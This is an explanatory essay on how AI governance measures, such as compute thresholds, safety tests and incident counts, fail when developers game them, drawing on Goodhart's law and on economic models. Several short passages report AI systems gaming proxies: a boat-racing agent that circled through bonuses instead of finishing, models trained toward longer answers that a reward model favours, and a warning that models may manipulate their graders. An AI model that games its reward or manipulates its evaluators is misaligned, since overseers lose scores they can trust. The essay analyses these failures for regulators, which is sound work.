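# Designing AI governance measures that stay useful when developers game them

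## What governance measures are for and what counts as gaming them

AI governance measures are numbers that governments use to decide which AI developers have legal duties, whether a developer has met them, and where to look for problems. Examples include the amount of computing used to develop a model, its scores on tests of dangerous skills, and the number of incidents in which it caused harm. Regulators rely on these numbers because they cannot observe the risk of severe harm directly. But once a number has consequences, developers have a reason to change it, and there are often easier ways to do that than making their systems safer.

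Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, whether developers had to report a model to the United States government depended on how many operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) they used to train it. The duty applied above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that both thresholds were to apply only until the Department of Commerce wrote its own definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

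The order was meant to inform the government about models capable enough to threaten public safety. That was its *goal*, the thing a regulator cares about and usually cannot observe directly. Its *measure*, the observable quantity that stands in for the goal, was training compute, the total number of operations that go into producing a model. Training compute was also a *target*, because the order attached a legal duty to it. A target is any measure on which a reward, a penalty or a duty depends, even one a developer might want to stay well away from. A measure that decides who must carry a duty, as this one did, is a *trigger*. Its *threshold*, the value at which the legal consequence changes, was 10²⁶ operations.

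A measure can trigger duties, determine who passes a test, or simply inform the regulator, and developers have reason to respond differently in each case.

When a measure triggers a duty, developers near the threshold have the most incentive to game it. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ can avoid the whole duty by stopping slightly early, or by arguing that some of the operations belong to a different model. Cutting a run of 5 × 10²⁶ by a tenth would still leave it well above the threshold. A regulator would then see *bunching*, an unusual number of cases just below the threshold.

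A mandatory test gives every developer it covers an incentive to focus on the test's content. A developer can find out what the examiners ask, train its model on similar questions and argue for easy test conditions. Once the model passes, the developer also has little reason to keep improving it.

Figures used only for information are manipulated less, because little depends on them. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their own programmes, noted that in the 1970s Chicago's vote counts had elaborate safeguards and its census had very few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while politicians had until recently made hardly any decisions with the census data. Figures lose this protection when decisions start to depend on them, and possibly sooner. If developers expect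 a regulator to act on incident counts next year, they have reason to be selective about what they count this year.

### Where the idea comes from

Central bankers ran into the problem in the early 1970s, when they tried to control inflation by controlling the quantity of money. Money can be counted in several ways, and each central bank targeted the total that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this, but the worst failures were in the totals that central banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, offered the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. Goodhart recounts this history in an encyclopedia entry, reposted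 on a central banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), and writes that he meant the law as a humorous aside and had no deeper analysis behind it.

British data show one such collapse. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Graham Hacche of the Bank of England fitted money demand equations to figures from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The broad total, M3, grew faster than predicted in nine of the ten. In eight of those quarters, the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen about one time in twenty. The predictions for the narrow total, M1, were much better, with only two errors that large.

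Hacche blamed the growth of M3 on the new system of monetary control that the British authorities adopted in 1971, an experience that Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called "troublesome and at times unhappy". The authorities dropped their ceilings on lending, the big banks gave up their agreements on interest rates, and banks began to bid against one another for large deposits. Interest-paying deposits became more attractive, and M3 swelled. Hacche's equations explained this growth better when he added the interest rate on certificates of deposit (receipts that banks issue for large deposits).

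The British episode is a poor example of gaming, even though it gave rise to Goodhart's law. In this account, the banks were competing for deposits under new rules, not trying to move M3, and an old relationship broke down as a by-product. Evidence from other countries fits Goodhart's observation more closely. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes work by the economist Andersen on a range of developed economies. In each one, the monetary total that policy targeted was related to the wider economy differently from the totals that policy left alone. Part of the breakdown may still have been due to chance, since a central bank that picks the total with the best record will sometimes pick one whose record was good partly by luck.

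Robert Lucas, an American economist, supplied a theory for this kind of failure in 1976. People take the current policy into account when they make decisions, so an equation that describes their behaviour under one policy need not describe it under another. The standard example is the link between high inflation and low unemployment. Economists inferred from past data that a government could raise employment by accepting higher inflation, but workers and firms who come to expect inflation build it into wages and prices, and the link disappears. Goodhart thought that his law contained the core of the Lucas critique and was somewhat more general, because it also covers the authorities. Officials who have announced a target like to report success, so they may adjust their own conduct to achieve it or overlook manipulation by the firms they supervise.

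Campbell had reached a similar conclusion from social policy, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that he arguably reached it first. Campbell's law holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to measure. One of his cases was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Some American forces under pressure to raise it corrupted the figure by not recording complaints that they had not solved. They also corrupted justice itself by rewarding burglars with lighter sentences for confessing to extra burglaries, which some of them had probably not committed.

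The version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She argued that the more a university expects good examination results from everyone, the less the results distinguish one student from another.

These claims differ in ways that matter to a regulator. Lucas made a point about forecasting, which applies even when there is no target and nobody cheats. Goodhart's claim is about control, and he hedged it with the word "tend". Campbell described a matter of degree, and only his law adds harm to the activity itself. Strathern's sentence, the most famous, is also the strongest because it includes neither a hedge nor degrees. Taken literally, it would mean that the 10²⁶ trigger stopped being a good measure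 on the day the order took effect, even if no developer had changed its plans.

The blog post *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes the economist Noah Smith, who considers even Goodhart's milder wording too broad. Places where people wash their hands more have less communicable disease, and this remained true after governments acted on it by passing rules for kitchen workers and teaching hand-washing in schools. Smith's example is a good one against the word "any", but it is less reassuring about measurement. Washing hands prevents disease even when a government requires it, whereas a kitchen whose licence depended on how much soap it used could pour soap down the drain instead of washing hands.

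### Improvement, avoidance, selection and fraud

Suppose a law requires developers to show that a model refuses at least 95 percent of a set of requests for help making weapons, and one developer's model refuses 80 percent. The developer might retrain the model until it recognises such requests however the user phrases them. The model then refuses more of these requests, both on the test and in actual use. This is *real improvement*, which the regulator hoped for.

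A developer might test twenty versions of a model under different settings and submit only the best result. That result is accurate, but the regulator never sees the other nineteen. This is *selective reporting*, and its legality depends on whether the law requires developers to submit every result. Altering the test logs, or submitting one model for testing and selling another, is *fraud* under almost any law.

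*Lawful avoidance* has a well-documented AI example. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, modified its A100 and H100 to comply and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, chips redesigned in this way were still significantly useful for training advanced models. A year later the department extended its controls to the A800 and H800, with a rule that took effect in less than a week. Because Nvidia had made no false statement and hidden no result, heavier penalties for dishonesty would not have stopped the sales, and the department needed a new rule.

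*Gaming* means moving a measure in the desired direction without matching progress toward the goal, so it includes avoidance, selection and fraud but not improvement. The developer's motive doesn't determine whether an action is gaming. For example, a developer that dislikes paperwork might train a smaller, less capable model to stay under a compute threshold. This is gaming only if the smaller model is no less dangerous than the larger one would have been.

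### Gaming and staleness

A measure can also stop serving its goal even when nobody has tried to game it. The Institute for Law and AI's article uses the term *governance misspecification* for both kinds of failure. It occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy and the rule, as courts and agencies apply it, does not serve its purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI wanted a program to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle through the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats, without finishing the race.

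The article uses a distinction from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer to classify misspecified rules. An *over-inclusive* rule covers conduct that its purpose gives no reason to cover. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so loosely that it included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. An *under-inclusive* rule misses conduct that it ought to cover. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth", and the Soviet Union developed missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit. A compute trigger can err both ways, covering a huge model that only forecasts the weather and missing a small one that helps to design pathogens. Some misfit is tolerable. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving,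 but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

A measure becomes stale when changes in technology widen the gap between what it measures and what it is meant to track. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers soon passed that speed. The government raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996, and 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then the speed of a single machine no longer mattered much, because anyone could link cheap computers that were not subject to export controls into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the metric stayed in force until 2006.

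Training compute can lose its usefulness as a measure in the same way. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a model to classify images from a standard collection with 93 percent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross a fixed compute threshold, including less remarkable ones, while more efficient methods allow capable models to stay below it.

One way to tell staleness from gaming is to ask whether the gap would have opened if developers had not known about the rule. Computers would have become faster without export controls, but the A800 exists only because of them. Staleness and gaming can still make each other worse, as when buyers who wanted to get round the controls could easily do so by using clusters. Changing a stale threshold is sensible, at least for a time. If developers are gaming the threshold, changing it may only give designers a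 new limit to design around, which is why the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised to control any redesigned chip "the very next day".

A measure can also be wrong from the start, even if nobody games it and technology doesn't change. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study of which entries in a patient's medical records best predict a stroke. Benign breast lumps and colonoscopies ranked near the top. The records showed who had seen a doctor and received a diagnosis, so the model largely identified people who use health care a lot.

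### Two senses in which a measure stays useful

Strathern's phrase "a good measure" conflates two properties that a regulator might want. A measure may *separate* risky cases from less risky ones, and it may be worth *pursuing*, meaning that developers do some good by trying to improve their results on it. A measure can lose either property without losing the other.

Suppose three developers have models that comply with 30, 12 and 4 percent of dangerous requests. A regulator introduces a test, and all three developers train their models for it. The models now comply with none of the requests on the test, and with 10, 6 and 3 percent of dangerous requests outside it. The test scores no longer distinguish the models, but all three models are safer than before.

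Now suppose the regulator counts incidents instead. The three developers have 40, 20 and 10 incidents a year, and under pressure to lower the counts, each starts recording only half of them. They report 20, 10 and 5. The ranking is still correct, so the regulator can use it to identify the worst developer, but the effort to lower the counts has not prevented any incidents.

A measure can stop distinguishing between developers or stop being a goal worth pursuing, and how much each loss matters depends on what the measure is for. A measure used as a trigger has to pick out the right developers, but it doesn't have to be a goal worth pursuing. A compulsory test on which everyone gets full marks may still be worth keeping if models would get worse without it. A measure that just informs people is useful only if it distinguishes between developers.

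## Four ways a measure comes apart from its goal

To repair a failing measure, a regulator needs to know why it is failing. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In their basic model, a regulator cannot see the goal, G, so it looks at a measure, M, and accepts every case in which M reaches some pass mark. Only the adversarial mechanism requires another party with its own aims. The other three can make a measure fail even if every developer is honest and none tries to game it.

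### Regressional: high scores include lucky errors

In the simplest model, M = G + error, where M is the measure, G is the goal, and the error averages zero and is unrelated to G. Cases chosen for a high M tend to have a high G, but they also tend to have positive errors. Suppose a city puts speed cameras at the twenty junctions that had the most crashes last year. Some of those junctions are dangerous and others were unlucky, so crashes there will probably fall next year even if the cameras do nothing. An AI regulator would overlook the same effect if it exempted the five models with the best safety scores from further inspection and expected them to do equally well on new questions.

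The size of the effect depends on how much of the variation in scores is due to error. If the goal and the error both follow normal distributions with mean zero, a model that scores m has an expected goal of

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)).

If the goal's variance is 4 and the error's is 1, four fifths of the variation in scores comes from the goal, and a score of 10 implies an expected goal of 8. With the variances swapped, the same score implies an expected goal of 2. The scores have a variance of 5 in both cases, so a regulator with a single list of scores can't tell which case it is in. It would have to test the same models again with new questions and see how much the scores changed.

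*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest of the four mechanisms to handle, because Bayes' rule gives the correction, while Manheim and Garrabrant write that it is unavoidable. Both are right, because a regulator can discount a score of 10 to 8 but still won't know which models were lucky. The discount changes the ranking only when some scores are noisier than others. If the goal has a variance of 4, a score of 10 on a long test with an error variance of 1 implies an expected goal value of 8, while a score of 12 on a short test with an error variance of 4 implies only 6.

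### Extremal: the relationship changes at extreme values

A measure may track its goal well in ordinary cases and badly in extreme ones. One of the two reasons Manheim and Garrabrant give is that the regulator's formula is too simple. A straight line can fit ordinary cases because the true curve is almost straight there, but selection then favors extreme cases, where the curve bends. For example, a regulator might plot dangerous skills against training compute for models trained with up to 10²⁵ operations, then extend the line to 10²⁷, where it has no data.

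The other reason is that a different process operates at the extremes. Wind gauges read too low in winds faster than they can handle, so an agency that has matched past readings to storm damage will underestimate the damage from the worst storms. Something similar could happen with refusal rates. Among AI models that refuse between 50 and 95 percent of dangerous requests, a higher rate may well mean a safer model. But a model that refuses all of them might do so because it refuses anything that mentions chemistry, and people with legitimate questions may then switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

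*Embedded Agency* points out that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the behaviour changes sharply. Ordinary data are enough to estimate how noisy a test is, but contain few or no extreme cases.

### Causal: moving the measure does not move the goal

Suppose careful developers test their models more thoroughly and so have more to report. Long safety reports will then tend to come from developers with safer models, and a regulator could use page count as a rough sign of care. But if the regulator requires every report to be 200 pages long, the reports will get longer without the models getting safer, because care produced both the length and the safety, and the rule changes only the length. This will happen even if developers comply in good faith.

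Something similar can happen in AI training, where developers often train language models to score well on a reward model, an automatic grader that has learned from human ratings. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains, if informative answers tend to be longer and better, the grader may learn to reward length, and training will then produce longer answers that are no better.

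Acting on a cause that a measure and its goal do share can also weaken the measure. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, students take two tests whose scores are correlated, partly because some students are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, the scores may rise, but the correlation between them will probably fall. The tests then distinguish less well between students, even if the training helped them.

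This can happen even when the regulator understands the system correctly. A planner with a perfect map of wind speeds can build so many windmills in one place that they slow the wind. The British money supply figures of the 1970s also fit this mechanism, because the authorities' new rules helped break the relationship they had relied on.

### Adversarial: someone else has different aims

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial mechanism by whether the regulator offers an incentive. Even without one, another party can exploit how the regulator selects. Suppose an agency licenses the models that score best on a safety test, and the test misses some risks. A developer with many candidate models can submit those whose profitable features carry risks the test misses. These features may be unrelated to the score across all candidates, but they will be common among the licensed models because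 the developer chose its submissions based on what the test misses.

When the regulator does offer an incentive, the result is a *cobra effect*. Le Breton's *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (2024) traces the name to a 2001 book by the German economist Horst Siebert. In the story, British officials in Delhi paid a bounty for dead cobras, residents bred cobras to collect it, and the breeders released their snakes when the officials cancelled the scheme. This probably never happened. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) found no evidence for it, but confirmed a similar story from Hanoi, which the historian Michael Vann discovered in French colonial archives. In the early twentieth century, the French administration there paid one cent for each rat's tail, and rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go so that they could breed.

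In the formal version of the cobra effect, someone finds and changes a cause of the measure that had never varied before. Before the bounty, nobody in Hanoi had a reason to cut the tail off a living rat, so a severed tail was good evidence of a dead rat. In an AI test, familiarity with the questions is such a cause. Once a licence depends on the score, some developers will train their models on the questions, and scores will rise for a reason the regulator has never had to consider. Selective reporting also raises scores, and it adds to the regressional error because the best of many results is partly due to luck.

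Manheim and Garrabrant link Campbell's law to the version without incentives, which doesn't fit well with Campbell's own evidence. The police forces that left complaints unrecorded had an incentive, because they were under pressure to raise their clearance rates. Their conduct looks more like a cobra effect. Adversarial failure doesn't require dishonesty. Nvidia, for example, legally redesigned its chips as a strategic response to a published limit.

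The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category, and that its definition refers to agents while the other definitions are statistical. The complaint is reasonable, because a developer games a test by exploiting noise, pushing the measure into an extreme range or changing a cause. The adversarial label therefore identifies who is responsible but not how the measure fails. The category is still useful to a regulator, because publishing a rule often makes gaming worse but doesn't make noise worse.

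### How far selection can go

*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation, which suggests that a regulator could avoid the worst of them by not pushing too hard. How hard it can push depends mainly on the *tails* of the distributions, meaning how often very large values occur. These values are extremely rare in *light-tailed* distributions, such as the normal distribution or the distribution of human height, and much less rare in *heavy-tailed* ones, such as the distribution of wealth.

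Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the models that pass as the pass mark rises without limit. They define four cases by what happens to these models' average goal value and, in two cases, to the correlation between goal and score.

| Case | Correlation among those that pass | Average goal of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
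| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

When the goal and the error are both normal, the case is usually benign. Let M = G + error, and let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if safer models tend to get more flattering errors and negative if riskier models do. For a high pass mark m,

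E[G | M above m] ~ (a + c)m / (a + b + 2c),

where the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches one as m grows. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the right-hand side is 0.8m, the same discount as before. The average goal keeps rising with the pass mark, but the correlation fades. It is about 0.89 across all models and about 0.37 among those scoring above 10. The models above 10 have an average goal of about 8.4, so they are a good group, but their scores are so close together that the differences between them are mostly noise. A regulator can trust such a test to find safe models and should not use it to decide which of the top models is safest.

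The benign result depends on the sign of a + c. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m, so a higher pass mark selects worse models. This could happen if the developers with the riskiest models put the most effort into preparing for the test. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule it out by assuming that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that a + c is positive, but a regulator can't safely assume this.

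Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, so if the error has the heavier tail, an extremely high score is probably due to a very large error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average goal of those that pass eventually falls back to the population average as the pass mark rises, so an extremely strict pass mark does no better than random selection. If the error instead has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal of those that pass rises without limit.

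The worst of the models that pass can also have the highest scores on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show this for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose the pass mark is 11 and errors above any large value average 1.5 times that value. A model with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, so such models that pass have an average error of 15 and an average score of 16. A model with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 11, so the average score is 16.5. The worse model needs a larger error to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the larger the average overshoot. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this negative correlation among top scorers "strong", which differs from how the table uses the word.

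The same power-law model gives a rule of thumb for how selective a regulator can safely be. If the correlation between goal and measure is 0.9, El-Mhamdi and Hoang advise against selecting fewer than the top 49 percent. At 0.99 the limit is 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits don't apply to every heavy-tailed error. In another of their examples, where both the goal and the error followed power laws, the harm appeared only at about the top one in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the highest scores become more informative.

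*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reads these results as evidence that the relative thickness of the tails mainly determines which case occurs, but acknowledges that the proofs cover only particular distributions. Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example is a reason for caution, because it shows that how errors relate to the goal can matter as much as how large they get. They constructed it so that models with lower goal values tend to have larger errors. As the pass mark rises, the average goal value of the models that pass falls to zero, its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. With a pass mark 100 times the smallest possible error, their formula gives an average of about one ten-thousandth for one heavy tail and one millionth for a somewhat lighter one, compared with 1 in the whole population.

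There is little evidence on whether a regulator should expect errors with light or heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two grader language models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by another model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. The researchers took this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but thought the errors were probably not independent of the goal. Errors in incident counts could be quite different, since they also depend on what developers choose to record.

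### Why a pass mark is safer than a ranking

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models. The test measures the safety of 990 of them perfectly, but a flaw adds an enormous bonus to the scores of the other ten, regardless of how safe they are. If the regulator passes the top half, all ten pass, but about five of them deserve to, so only about five of the 500 passes are mistakes. If the regulator instead gives an award to the top ten, every winner has an inflated score, and on average the winners are no safer than the 1,000 models as a whole. The size of the bonus makes no difference once a model is above the pass mark, but it can lift an unsafe model into the top ten.

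Research on AI training also supports moderate selection. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) analyses a system that generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Limiting the number of answers prevents the severe form of the failure, even with some heavy-tailed scores. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an AI agent with sufficiently constrained capabilities can improve on the present situation if its proxy is suitably chosen, but that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing an imperfect proxy would cause a catastrophe. Neither result gives regulators a numerical stopping point, and both concern machines that optimise a score rather than firms that respond to a law.

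### What changes when developers know the rule

Most of these proofs assume a fixed population of cases. Each case's goal value and measurement error are already set, and the pass mark only determines which cases the regulator keeps. But a developer who knows the pass mark can change the population.

In the example where the goal has a variance of 4 and the error has a variance of 1, a score of 10 implies an expected goal of 8. Suppose that after the rule takes effect, developers coach their models for the test. Coaching adds 3 points to the average score without making any model safer, and because some developers coach more than others, the variance of the error rises to 4. A score of 10 now implies an expected goal of only 3.5. The formula still holds, but a regulator that uses the old average and variances will still estimate the goal at 8.

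AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, have this weakness. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three ways a benchmark score stops reflecting a model's ability: training data that include the test questions, selective reporting, and tuning the model to its raters' preferences. All three are responses to the use of a fixed sample of questions as a test.

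El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple case of the problem. A program recommended content to a user for 100 rounds, and the user's tastes drifted towards whatever the program had already shown. The measure for choosing between programs was right about the user's original taste but underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the program, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The best version scored 56,539 on the goal, but the version with the highest measure scored only 986. The simulation shows that feedback alone can ruin a measure, but nobody in it was trying to cheat, so it doesn't show what a strategic developer would do. Majka and El-Mhamdi also leave adversaries for future work, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that the patterns it found may not hold once AI models can manipulate their graders.

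Other fields study strategic behavior directly. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) points to work on *strategic classification*, which examines how people respond to a published decision rule, and on *performative prediction*, in which a prediction changes the data it is about. For a regulator, the tail results are best read as a warning about how a measure can fail before anyone games it. They don't establish a limit on how badly it can fail once gaming starts, or whether a gamed score still carries information.

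### What each mechanism implies for a remedy

If the problem is regressional, the regulator needs better measurement, such as more questions and repeated tests, and should discount the highest scores. If it is extremal, the regulator should stop giving credit for scores beyond the range where it has checked the measure against outcomes, since more precision in the ordinary range won't help. This is another argument for a pass mark with no reward for exceeding it.

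For a causal problem, the regulator needs an experiment, or at least a trial period, to find out whether raising the measure also advances the goal. If it doesn't, the regulator can sometimes require whatever produced both the measure and the goal, such as the safety tests themselves instead of long reports about them. For an adversarial problem, the regulator has to change what developers know, can do or stand to gain, by keeping test questions secret, using several measures or lowering the stakes of each one.

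The remedies can also conflict. If a regulator publishes its test questions, outside researchers can find the faulty ones and reduce the error, but developers can train their models on the published questions. Keeping the questions secret makes such training harder but leaves more faults uncorrected. A regulator has to judge whether noise or gaming damages its measure more, and the answer may change once developers have had time to respond.

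## When a gamed measure still carries information

How much a developer games a measure depends on how much it would gain from a better score and what it takes to get one. Economists and computer scientists have modeled this choice, and their models can help a regulator decide how much should depend on a measure and how to interpret the scores once developers have responded to it.

### Rewarding one task among several

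Many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output well, and economic theory in the 1980s struggled to explain why. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) pointed out that most jobs have several parts, some much easier to measure than others. A factory that pays by the piece gets more pieces, but its workers may make them badly or neglect the machines.

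For an AI regulator, the measured task might be training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the unmeasured one guarding the model against theft. Suppose that both are equally valuable, that the measure has no noise, and that developers do some of the unmeasured work anyway. With costs scaled so that an extra unit of either task adds 1 to the cost of the next unit of the same task, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula reduces to

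best reward = 1 − c,

where c is what an extra unit of one task adds to the cost of the next unit of the other. If the tasks don't affect each other, c is 0 and the best reward is 1, the full value of the measured work. If they compete for the same engineers and c is 0.5, the reward should fall to 0.5. If they help each other, as when software that detects misuse also detects break-ins, c is negative, and at −0.5 the reward should rise to 1.5.

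Sometimes the best reward for a measured task is no reward. Suppose a homeowner could offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time, but also wants careful work, which is very hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without care, that the builder can switch freely between care and speed, and that he will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee. Any bonus for speed then draws all his effort away from care, so the homeowner should offer none. These assumptions fit AI developers poorly. Developers can hire more people, so one kind of safety work need not displace another entirely, and a regulator that trusted them to do enough safety work without incentives would have little need for a measure. For AI developers, Holmstrom and Milgrom's result therefore supports modest rewards better than it supports having none.

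### How much should depend on a gameable score

Gaming is another task a developer can spend effort on, but one the regulator doesn't want done. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when manipulating a measure wastes resources, the best incentive balances that waste against the genuine work the incentive encourages.

A small example shows the balance. A developer chooses an amount of real safety effort, e, and an amount of gaming, g, which cost it e²/2 and g²/2. Its score is e + kg, so k is the number of points that a unit of gaming adds. If each point earns a reward of β, the developer gains most by choosing e = β and g = kβ. Let a unit of real effort be worth 1 to society, and count the developer's costs as costs to society too. The net benefit is then

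β − β²/2 − k²β²/2,

which is highest when β = 1/(1 + k²).

| Points per unit of gaming (k) | Best reward (β) | Real effort | Gaming | Score | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the regulator kept the reward at 1, the net benefit would be zero when k is 1 and −1.5 when k is 2. The regulator should therefore lower the reward as gaming gets easier, but seldom to zero, because a small reward always produces some real effort and very little gaming. The score is the same in all three rows even though real effort falls by four fifths, so the regulator can't tell from the score alone which row it is in.

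A regulator worried about catastrophes might not care how much money developers waste on gaming. In this example, it would keep raising the reward, because real effort rises with the reward. This stops working when gaming and safety work draw on the same people. If the cost is (e + g)²/2, the developer puts all its effort into whichever activity earns more points per hour. It does only real work when k is below 1 and only gaming when k is above 1, however large the reward.

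George Baker found in a 1992 model that incentives should be weaker than standard theory suggested when measures are imperfect. His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes performance measures by two properties. *Risk* is the noise in a measure. *Distortion* is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what serves the goal, which can be pictured as the angle between two arrows. In the example above, the angle is 0 degrees when k is 0. It rises to 45 degrees when k is 1, which halves the best achievable benefit, and to about 63 degrees when k is 2, which reduces the benefit to a fifth of its undistorted level. Repeating a test reduces risk but not distortion, so a test that gives the same result every time may still deserve little weight.

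*Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), a discussion paper on car dealership managers' bonus contracts, found that firms appeared to base the main bonus on the best available measure, judged by its risk, distortion and openness to manipulation. These properties also affected how much weight firms gave the measure, and firms used other measures to balance the incentives it created.

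### Moving the pass mark

Many safety rules set a pass mark instead of rewarding each point. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) modelled such rules as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads it and may then alter what Jury will see, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection in the model, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. For example, the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but if a school used it to decide admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

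Suppose each faked point on a safety test costs a firm 1, a license is worth 2, and the regulator wants to license only firms whose true safety level is above 10. Firms will fake up to 2 points, so a pass mark of 10 would let in every firm above 8. With a mark of 12, a firm at 10.5 fakes 1.5 points and passes, while a firm at 9.5 would need to fake 2.5 and doesn't try. The regulator then licenses exactly the firms above 10, even though many of their scores are false.

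Every firm with a true level between 10 and 12 would score 12, and no firm would score between 10 and 12. A regulator could infer from this pattern that firms were responding to the mark, but it could not rank the firms bunched at 12.

The adjustment works only if the regulator knows what faking costs. If a faked point costs p, the correct mark is 10 + 2/p, so if p falls from 1 to 0.5 for every firm, the mark should rise from 12 to 14. This is simple arithmetic with one score, but Hardt and colleagues proved that when firms can alter many features at different costs, even an approximately best rule can be too hard to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for rules that are only locally best.

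A stricter mark also burdens deserving firms. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the *social burden* as the average cost that deserving applicants must bear to be accepted. If the true levels of deserving firms are spread evenly from 10 to 20, the burden is 0.05 with a mark of 11 and 0.2 with a mark of 12. The stricter mark keeps out the firms between 9 and 10 but quadruples the burden. Milli and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of costs, tightening a rule against gaming increases this burden whenever it improves accuracy. They recommend weighing accuracy against the burden, which will often mean choosing a mark between the naive one and the most accurate one.

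They also showed that the burden can fall disproportionately on already disadvantaged groups. Among AI developers, that could mean small firms with no specialists in preparing for tests. The mark of 12 also penalises firms that refuse to fake, because such a firm at 11 will fail while a firm at 10.5 that fakes will pass.

### When some firms are better at gaming

Suppose one firm can fake points at half the usual cost. It can afford to fake almost four points, so it passes with any true level above 8. Raising the mark to 14 would stop it from passing with a true level below 10, but would also fail every other firm between 10 and 12. No single mark now sorts the firms correctly, although a mark of 14 would if every firm could fake points at half the cost. The sorting fails because gaming costs differ between firms, and a regulator can't correct for that difference by changing the mark for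 everyone.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study people who differ in their *natural action*, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their *gaming ability*, which is how easily they can do more. An observer sees only the resulting action, which depends on both. As the stakes rise, that action becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action. Showing it to more observers can also make it less informative for the existing ones. If a safety score that only a regulator used began to affect insurance premiums and sales, it could become a worse guide for the regulator.

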